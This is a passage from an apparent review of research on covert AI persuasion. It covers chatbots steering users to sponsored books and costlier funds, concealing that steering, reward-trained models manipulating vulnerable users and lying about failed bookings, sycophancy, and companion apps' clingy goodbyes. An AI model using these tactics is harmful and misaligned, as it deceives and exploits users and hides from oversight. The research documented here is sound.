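| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
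| Chat, labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Chat, concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Ordering alone had little effect. When the chat only placed sponsored books prominently, people chose them about 7 percentage points more often than chance, which was not significantly different from search. Letting the model write persuasive descriptions added another 34 points, equivalent to changing the choice of nearly half the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book. The experiment did not test the effect of selecting which books to show, because the software always supplied one sponsored book in every five. A real shop could supply three in every five, or leave out a rival publisher's books.

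Participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. Most people in the persuasion group noticed no bias, but those who did scored 80 per cent on average. People in the search group who reported bias did little better than chance at naming the sponsored books, so some of the suspicion was a false alarm.

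#### What the models wrote

Salvi and colleagues listed eleven tactics and had three language models label every description, counting a tactic only if all three agreed. They compared sponsored books with the others in the same conversation. In the persuasion group, superlatives or emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. The chatbots were also more likely to link a sponsored book to the user's tastes (by 65 points), make flattering claims about its reception that could not be confirmed from the catalogue (43 points) and cite its popularity as a reason to read it (33 points).

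Unsponsored books were described less favourably. Caveats, such as a warning that some readers find the pacing slow, were 55 points more common for them, and flat descriptions that read like a genre label were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Provably false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so a fact-checker would have caught little of this. The other four tactics on the list were unfavourable comparisons, uncheckable criticism, provably false criticism, and presenting the sponsorship itself as a mark of quality.

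Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot attached more caveats to the rival books, followed by those where it described the rivals more flatly and those where it appealed more to personal taste. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models persuade more by running down the alternatives than by praising the sponsored book. The evidence for this is limited because almost every sponsored book received lavish praise, which left few conversations without it for comparison. The models also chose their tactics during the conversation, so some users may have both prompted more caveats and been easier to persuade anyway.

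#### Why concealment was costly but still worked

Concealment reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points, because the tactics that persuade people are also easy to notice. The researchers told the models to avoid raising suspicion and to keep all the descriptions similar in length. The gap in length between descriptions of sponsored and other books fell from 67 words to 29, the gap in personal appeals halved, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. Together, the measured differences in tactics and language statistically account for over 90 per cent of the drop in persuasion.

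The concealed version still achieved 1.8 times the search rate. Caveats remained 38 points more common for the rival books, and personal appeals 33 points more common for the sponsored one. An honest bookseller also adds caveats and mentions a customer's tastes, so no single sentence reveals the slant. To notice it, a user would need to know how the chatbot would have described the same book without a sponsor. Users were not significantly more likely to notice a bias than people in the search group.

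An operator therefore has to choose between selling more and being harder to catch. In this experiment, the more overt version led to far more sales, and over three-quarters of its users still did not notice the steering.

#### Labels, cash and second thoughts

The labels and the warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may help somewhat. The researchers also tested the labels about two weeks after the unlabelled version, on newly recruited people. With the labels, more than half of the participants still chose a book that they knew, or could easily have known, someone had paid to promote. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the advice they were reading. This could also explain why only 40 per cent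 of this group reported a bias, though some may have felt that promotion they had been told about was not "bias".

To test whether people valued the books they had chosen, the researchers offered them $1 instead. Only about a third kept their book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and there were no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. A more cautious reading is that steering did little harm here. All five books came from a search for what the user had requested, and one was marked as sponsored at random, so it was about as suitable as the rest. The test also cannot show whether people would have liked another book better.

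The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again. Of the roughly 150 people in the persuasion group who had kept their book, 26 now took the dollar, while 5 switched the other way. The search group barely changed. Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop in the chat groups to reactance. People who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as those who had not, which suggests that they had not learned from the labels what they learned from the debriefing.

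All five models were effective. In the persuasion group, the rates ranged from 48 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 68 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, but with only about 80 people per model, the differences could be due to chance. These figures measure what the models can do for an operator who asks, and are little guide to how readily they would comply for a real shop. The instructions for the persuasion and concealment groups stated that participants had consented to being deceived, which may have made compliance more likely.

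### A fund that always pays less

Salvi's experiment could not show whether a chatbot can steer people into a worse choice, because the sponsored books were as good as the others. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) built a task with a provably wrong answer. Participants first decided how much of an allowance of 100 units to invest in each of six rounds. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3 per cent.

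Someone who invests 100 units a round has 98 left after A's first fee, and 91 per cent of that is 89.2. With B, she has 94 left, and 97 per cent of that is 91.2. The index then multiplies both figures by the same amount, so B pays more whether the market rises or falls. For someone who invests 30, the figures are 25.5 for A and 23.3 for B, so A always pays more. The two funds pay the same at about 67 units. At any other amount, one fund is worse in every market, although the choice can look like a matter of taste because each fund has one lower fee.

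The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It picked the better fund 99 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally, so its bad advice was not due to poor arithmetic. In the experiment, the researchers randomly told it to promote one fund or the other. One version appeared simply as an AI adviser. Another appeared as advice from the investor's "bank", a second participant who earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund, and investors knew about this incentive. For comparison, the researchers also paid human advisers for successful promotion. Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund.

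| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could help people or mislead them, depending on one line of its instructions. When it promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better fund fell by 29 percentage points, or nearly half. Lay advisers had about half that effect. A smaller group of self-described professional financial advisers was not significantly less effective than the chatbots at selling the worse fund.

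Disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference, but the disclosure was vague. Investors knew that the bank could gain from their decision but not which fund it would gain from, although they could have guessed from the recommendation. In the book experiment, the label identified the exact product and still had no significant effect, so vagueness is probably not the whole explanation.

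People who would have chosen well on their own were also vulnerable. Among those who had invested enough for B to be the better fund, 88 per cent chose it without advice, but only 48 per cent did when a chatbot promoted A. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. But many of these investors may have been right by accident, because they followed the common rule of picking the lower percentage fee, and people are easily talked out of a rule they cannot justify. Good advice most helped those who had invested less, for whom that rule gave the wrong answer. Only 28 per cent of them chose correctly without advice, compared with 74 to 86 per cent when a chatbot promoted the better fund.

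The persuasion was quick, with investors most often sending just one message. About nine in ten chatbot conversations mentioned the funds' fees, compared with eight in ten human ones. Each fund had one fee that was lower than the other fund's, so a chatbot could argue for either fund by emphasizing its lower fee. Neither the kinds of argument nor the style of language explained why the chatbots were more persuasive than humans. A language model's ratings of how persuasive each conversation was did account for much of the difference, but that explanation is nearly circular.

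At the index's average rate of growth, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested everything only about six pence. People may check advice more carefully when their pension depends on it, though real fees are also harder to compare. Satisfaction differed little between good and bad advice. On a five-point scale, the neutral chatbot averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

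EU financial law already forbids firms from giving staff incentives to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that programming a chatbot to favour a product falls under a comparable rule. They also propose that firms screen recommendations for products that are worse than an available equivalent in every outcome. This screen would have caught the bad advice in their experiment, but it would miss a chatbot that steers Elena to the bond, because the bond is better for her in some circumstances and worse in others.

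### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

Autocomplete can influence the opinions people express when they only want help with wording, whereas someone who asks for a recommendation expects to hear an opinion. Researchers found this effect in short product reviews before they found it in politics. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when the predictive text leaned positive, and more negative ones when it leaned negative.

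Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue one side, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the finished posts. Writers with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion as their own in a survey afterwards.

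The first result might only reflect laziness, since accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing. The survey answers are harder to explain that way, because the assistant was no longer supplying the words. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people. The questions included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in education, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

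Participants' writing moved towards the assistant's position, and so did their answers in the later survey. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This rules out the simplest explanation, that people adopt a view because they have endorsed it in writing. Reading the suggestions must have been enough to change the views of at least some participants.

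Reading the suggestions doesn't fully explain the effect either, because the interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism. People writing alone search their memory for things to say, but with an assistant they start to evaluate and elaborate on its suggestions. Someone writing about the death penalty who would have thought first of wrongful convictions may instead be deciding whether to accept a sentence about deterrence. Even if she rejects it, she has thought about deterrence and may never have thought of wrongful convictions. In effect, the assistant selects which considerations she weighs, much as a shopping chatbot selects which products a customer sees.

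Most participants did not notice the bias, and many called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to The Transmitter. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the task and debriefed others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes. The survey came soon after the writing, so it does not show how long the shift lasted.

A warning gives people a reason to discount the suggestions, but no way to do it. A writer who knows that her assistant favours one view still does not know what she would have thought of without it. Elena has the same problem with a shortlist, because even if she knows that the bank favours its own products, she cannot consider an account she has never heard of.

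Training people may work better than warning them. Fan and colleagues had some of their 274 participants role-play a language model being trained, while the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots: one asked for a charitable donation, one tried to extract money for no stated reason, and one recommended hotels, marking some as "Featured". Across the three, the role-play lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, with a margin of error from 4 to 65 per cent. The hotel chatbot is the closest to hidden steering, and people who had done the role-play spent about a third longer with it and rated it as more truthful than the video group did. The charity appeal also became less successful after the role-play, so the training may have made people harder to persuade in general, even when a request deserved their agreement.

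## Flattery, emotional pressure and the training that rewards them

The chatbots that promoted sponsored books and costly funds were following researchers' instructions, but a model can also become manipulative without being told to. Developers usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. If the ratings come from users pressing a thumbs-up button, the training favours whatever makes people press it, which includes both accurate answers and compliments. If a company instead rewards the time people spend in the app, replies that make it awkward to leave will score well.

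### A gain too small to see in the average

Suppose a bank trains its chatbot on customers' thumbs-up ratings, and 2 per cent of customers are easily swayed. These customers approve manipulative replies 95 per cent of the time and honest ones 60 per cent. The other 98 per cent of customers approve honest replies 80 per cent of the time. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 80 = 79.6 per cent approval. A chatbot that manipulates only the easily swayed customers and is honest with the rest gets 0.02 × 95 + 0.98 × 80 = 80.3 per cent.

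The overall rise is only 0.7 points, even though the rise among the vulnerable customers is 35 points. The bank would need about 50,000 ratings of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the overall difference, and would then conclude that the new version was better. Reading transcripts might not help either, because a random sample of 100 conversations would include two vulnerable customers on average, and 13 per cent of such samples would include none.

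Manipulating everyone would lower overall approval to 51 per cent if customers who are not vulnerable approved manipulative replies only half the time. A model would therefore get higher approval by manipulating only the customers it identifies as vulnerable, and it need not identify them very accurately. Manipulation raises the chance of approval by 35 points with a vulnerable customer and lowers it by 30 with anyone else, so it increases overall approval as long as at least 47 per cent of the people the model targets are vulnerable.

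Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

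In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Some were "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. When only 2 per cent were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage those users' plans while giving the others sound advice. It identified the gameable users from background information about each user, even when that information did not describe anyone as gullible.

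In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

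Ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. But even without safety training, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on these tests, probably because the test questions did not resemble the conversations in which the models had learned to manipulate users.

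Williams and colleagues assumed that gameable users exist and instructed simulated users to act like them. The experiment shows how models trained with such users behave, but not how common such users are. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

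### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A commercial example followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

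The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode does not isolate the effect of training on user ratings.

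Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. The user trial was bound to be reassuring because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had increased. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' concerns block a launch.

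Users noticed this failure within days because the model flattered people indiscriminately. A model that flattered only a susceptible 2 per cent of users might have stayed in use much longer.

Models do not seem to have become steadily more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time.

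### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, and the share rose to more than half among some of the longest ones.

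The researchers audited six popular apps, sending 200 goodbyes to each after a short chat. They call these "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversation. Two of the researchers classified the replies. PolyBuzz used emotional manipulation in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57 per cent, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.ai in 26.5 per cent and Chai in 13.5 per cent, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, used none.

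The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

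| Tactic | Example from the reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
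| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation. People sent about sixteen times as many messages after an appeal to fear of missing out, but from a very low base, and they stayed less than a minute and a half longer. The comparison also makes this tactic look more effective than it is, because a plain goodbye doesn't invite a reply the way "one more thing" does. An innocent question about tomorrow's plans might also have kept people talking.

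De Freitas and colleagues statistically linked the extra messages to curiosity when Jessie hinted at having more to say, and to anger under all five tactics. The anger, which they interpret as reactance, produced more messages but not significantly more time, which suggests brief protests. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt, possibly because people feel little obligation to a chatbot they have just met. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it.

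If a company trained its model to maximise the number of messages, an angry reply such as "Are you threatening me?" would count as a success. The company might later lose customers because of that anger, since people who read the restraint and neglect messages were much more inclined to quit. Messages that used fear of missing out did not have this effect, although readers recognised them as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations would therefore have good reason to keep using fear of missing out, the most effective tactic.

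The audit does not show why the apps behave this way. Their operators may have asked for clinginess, or training may have rewarded it. Users who wanted a possessive partner may also have created some characters. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics. It has no paid extras, which fits the theory that revenue drives the tactics, but six apps are too few to test that theory.

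The experiments provide little evidence about long relationships. In a third one, fear of missing out worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but many people talk to the same companion for months, and guilt might affect them more.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is easy to detect when a model agrees with a false factual claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" both disagrees with them and flatters them.

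Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. Not all of this is flattery, since an independent adviser would also sometimes disagree with the forum. The models were also given statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and when they took a clear position they endorsed the statement 47 per cent of the time. A typical model took no clear position in the large majority of its replies.

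In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right", about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. One possible reason for the effects is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

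People nevertheless rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Training on user approval would reward replies that get this kind of feedback.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with an impartial one. The sycophantic version lowered people's satisfaction with their real social interactions, according to a summary in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

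#### Warnings

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the conflict conversation with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to a sycophantic chatbot. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI. A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this can damage relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no measurable effect. Both explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return. But the warnings did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery may work by making them feel understood and cared for, which the warnings did not change.

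The contrast between appeal and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect. They also lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 to 0.09, but this was not significant. Given the margins of error, the second effect could be as large as about 0.2, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. Warnings may help slightly, but the experiment makes a large benefit unlikely.

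#### Flattery that still informs

To study sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a range of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations compared with the gap among people who had no chatbot. It should have widened if people simply absorbed the arguments, and 82 per cent of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it significantly.

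Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn from the advice while allowing for the flattery. Suppose Elena asks a chatbot about a savings plan, and it praises 95 per cent of good plans and 85 per cent of bad ones. If she knows this, its praise should raise her confidence in the plan only from 50 to 53 per cent. If she thinks it praises just 20 per cent of bad plans, the same praise raises her confidence to 83 per cent. The more she underestimates the flattery, the more it misleads her. In the experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning, which fits this account.

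This result is compatible with the findings on personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval. A chatbot can also supply facts and counterarguments about an investment, but it gets only one side's account of a quarrel. An average over 1,500 people could hide harm to a few susceptible people.

The two studies also differ on what users want. Cheng and colleagues expect sycophancy to persist because users prefer it, but participants in the other experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both could be true if people like roughly the amount of flattery that current models provide, in which case companies would have little reason to increase or remove it.

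### False beliefs with two authors

A flattering reply can do more than approve of what someone already thinks. In *Hallucinating with AI*, later published in *Philosophy & Technology*, Osler (2025) argues that people and chatbots can build false beliefs together. The argument draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across a person and their tools. For someone who keeps every address in a notebook, the notebook is part of how they remember, so a wrong address in it becomes an error in their memory.

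A chatbot can introduce errors in the same way, but it can also affirm and elaborate on the user's own errors. Suppose Elena suspects her brother is after her savings and mentions that he has twice asked about her account. The chatbot calls her worry understandable and asks whether he has changed in other ways. She recalls that he has been visiting more often, and it replies that this may be part of a pattern. Soon she has a detailed theory that she and the chatbot have built together. A notebook would only have stored the suspicion, while a friend who knew her brother might have questioned it. In Osler's account, the chatbot is both a tool for thinking and an apparent companion, whose agreement makes a belief feel shared.

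Osler's examples include Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his Replika companion that he was an assassin and then, in 2021, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Such cases illustrate how a delusion can develop in conversation, but they don't show whether it would have developed anyway or how often chatbots validate false beliefs in ordinary use.

The philosopher Osler is pessimistic about the remedy because companies profit from engagement. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports Osler's example of OpenAI promising to make the new ChatGPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users complained in August 2025 that it was less sycophantic.

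### Whether flattery without an aim is manipulation

A chatbot may be sycophantic without having a hidden objective and without anyone having intended it to flatter. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because their definition requires intent. Users can also see that the chatbot is agreeing with them, and much of this agreement is harmless. Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, points out that information technology often has to take people at their word. Someone who wants help complaining to a landlord about broken heating does not want the chatbot to question whether it is really broken.

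Dropping the requirement of intent creates its own problem, which Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* illustrates with a man called Daniel. Another person triggers in him a sudden desire to get drunk and relive a past relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but that person has not manipulated him. A chatbot that bypasses someone's reasoning by accident may likewise not be manipulating them.

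The case for calling it manipulation rests on how the chatbot came to behave this way. A model trained on approval flatters people because flattery won approval during training, whether or not they deserved it, whereas the effect on Daniel does not explain why the other person acted as they did. The model's flattery fits Klenk's account of manipulation as indifferent influence. Flattery can also meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition when it exploits people's fondness for praise in a way likely to make their decisions worse.

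The user also lacks information she needs to judge the compliment, even if no one is deliberately hiding it. When the chatbot calls Elena's plan to buy the bond prudent, she can't tell whether it would have said the same about leaving the money where it was, had she been leaning that way. If it would have, the compliment is no evidence about the bond, and presenting it as an assessment misrepresents it.

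The second answer is therefore better when people want an honest judgement, and the first is better when they have asked for encouragement or know to discount the praise. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, flattery affected participants more when they considered their adviser objective.

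## Reactance and the other defences that covert influence avoids

Suppose the bank's chatbot tells Elena, "You must move your savings into our bond today." She may refuse even if she had been inclined to buy it, because she resents the order. This resistance is called reactance. It is one of several defences people have against influence, most of which work only if the person notices the attempt.

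### From a threatened freedom to resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe it in four steps. A person has a freedom, such as leaving her money where it is or holding an opinion. Something threatens that freedom. The threat arouses reactance, and she tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to do the opposite of what the message demands, which researchers call a boomerang effect. She may also encourage others to do the same, or disparage whoever put pressure on her.

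People regard something as a freedom only if they know about it and feel able to use it. This helps explain why hidden steering meets so little resistance. If the chatbot forbids Elena to open an account with a competitor, it threatens a freedom. She loses the same option if the chatbot leaves that account off its shortlist, but she feels no threat because she never knew the account existed.

How strongly people react depends on how severe the threat is, how strongly they believe that someone intends to persuade them, and their state of mind. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, it aroused no more than a supportive message did. A system that first makes people doubt their own judgement might therefore weaken their resistance to orders, although the experiment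 did not test this.

For decades, researchers inferred reactance from its results, such as boomerang effects. In 2005, Dillard and Shen compared four ways of measuring it directly. The best was an "intertwined" model, in which reactance consists of anger combined with negative thoughts about the message, such as counter-arguments. Their questionnaire, reproduced in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, measures the threat ("The message tried to pressure me") and the anger ("This message makes me feel irritated") separately. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which a sequence of threat followed by reactance fitted the data better than the alternatives.

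### How strong the reaction is

Most experiments compare a forceful message, with words like "must", to a mild one, with words like "perhaps". Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 on reactance to messages. Forceful language increased anger (correlation 0.21), negative thoughts (0.17) and reactance overall (0.20).

These effects are small. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and one of 0.20 means that the wording accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in people's reactance. Someone who reads the forceful version will report more reactance than someone who reads the mild one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the wording made no difference.

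The link between reactance and persuasion is about as weak. Li and Shi found that persuasion correlated at −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts. If both links are causal, multiplying their correlations gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion. The reduction through anger is 0.21 × 0.23, or about 0.05, equivalent to a tenth of a standard deviation. Negative thoughts add at most another 0.06 standard deviations. This estimate may still be too high, because people who already dislike the advice are probably both angrier and harder to persuade.

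*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) drew broadly similar conclusions from 35 health studies with 10,658 participants, but the results varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Some forceful messages provoke almost nobody. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, an organ donation experiment with 1,350 people, forceful wording made people feel slightly more threatened. But when the messages stressed benefits, average anger was 1.82 with forceful wording and 1.81 without it.

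A manipulator therefore gains only a little by avoiding a bossy tone. Hiding the aim of a conversation lets the manipulator avoid a second defence, which does not require the target to be angry.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Persuasion knowledge is people's recognition that someone is trying to persuade them, together with what they know about how such attempts work. Friestad and Wright introduced the idea in consumer research in 1994. A customer who recognises a sales pitch may stay calm and give it less weight.

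This is often the right response, because an advocate selects evidence. Suppose Elena thinks a proposed policy is as likely to be good as bad, and an adviser cites three studies, all favourable. Suppose that 70 per cent of studies would be favourable if the policy were good and 30 per cent if it were bad. If the adviser picked the studies at random, they should raise her confidence in the policy from 50 to 93 per cent. If the adviser searched a large literature for favourable studies, it could have found three either way, so they should not change her confidence. She therefore needs to know the adviser's aim to decide how much weight to give the studies.

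A system can deal with these defences in three ways. It can hide its intent, so that people have no reason to become suspicious. It can soften its language, so that they feel free to refuse. Or it can turn their resistance against someone else, for example by telling them that an independent expert's advice is an attempt to control them. There is good evidence that hiding intent works, some evidence that softening language does, and indirect evidence for turning resistance against someone else.

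### What people object to

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied how people judge AI persuasion before they encounter it. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on the issue and wanted to talk to people about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether it used a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

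The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens my freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Makes me avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
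| Lowers my view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| I would take part | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 (neither significant) |

People disliked both persuasive intent and the use of AI, apparently for different reasons. The intent to persuade increased the perceived threat to freedom by about half a standard deviation, as reactance theory predicts. Using AI increased it much less, but made the outreach about as unacceptable as persuasive intent did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people consider a machine the wrong sort of participant in political conversation. In an additional analysis, using AI had a larger effect than persuasive intent on agreement that "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate".

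The researchers predicted that AI would make persuasive intent seem worse. It did not in either country, and in Britain AI and persuasive intent together did less damage on four of the six measures than the sum of their separate effects.

An operator therefore has reason to hide both its aim and its use of AI. But nobody in this study received a persuasive message, so the answers show what people disapprove of but not what would change their minds. Their disapproval also had little effect on how willing they said they were to take part. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively favourably to the idea of talking to an AI.

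### Disclosing the machine and disclosing the aim

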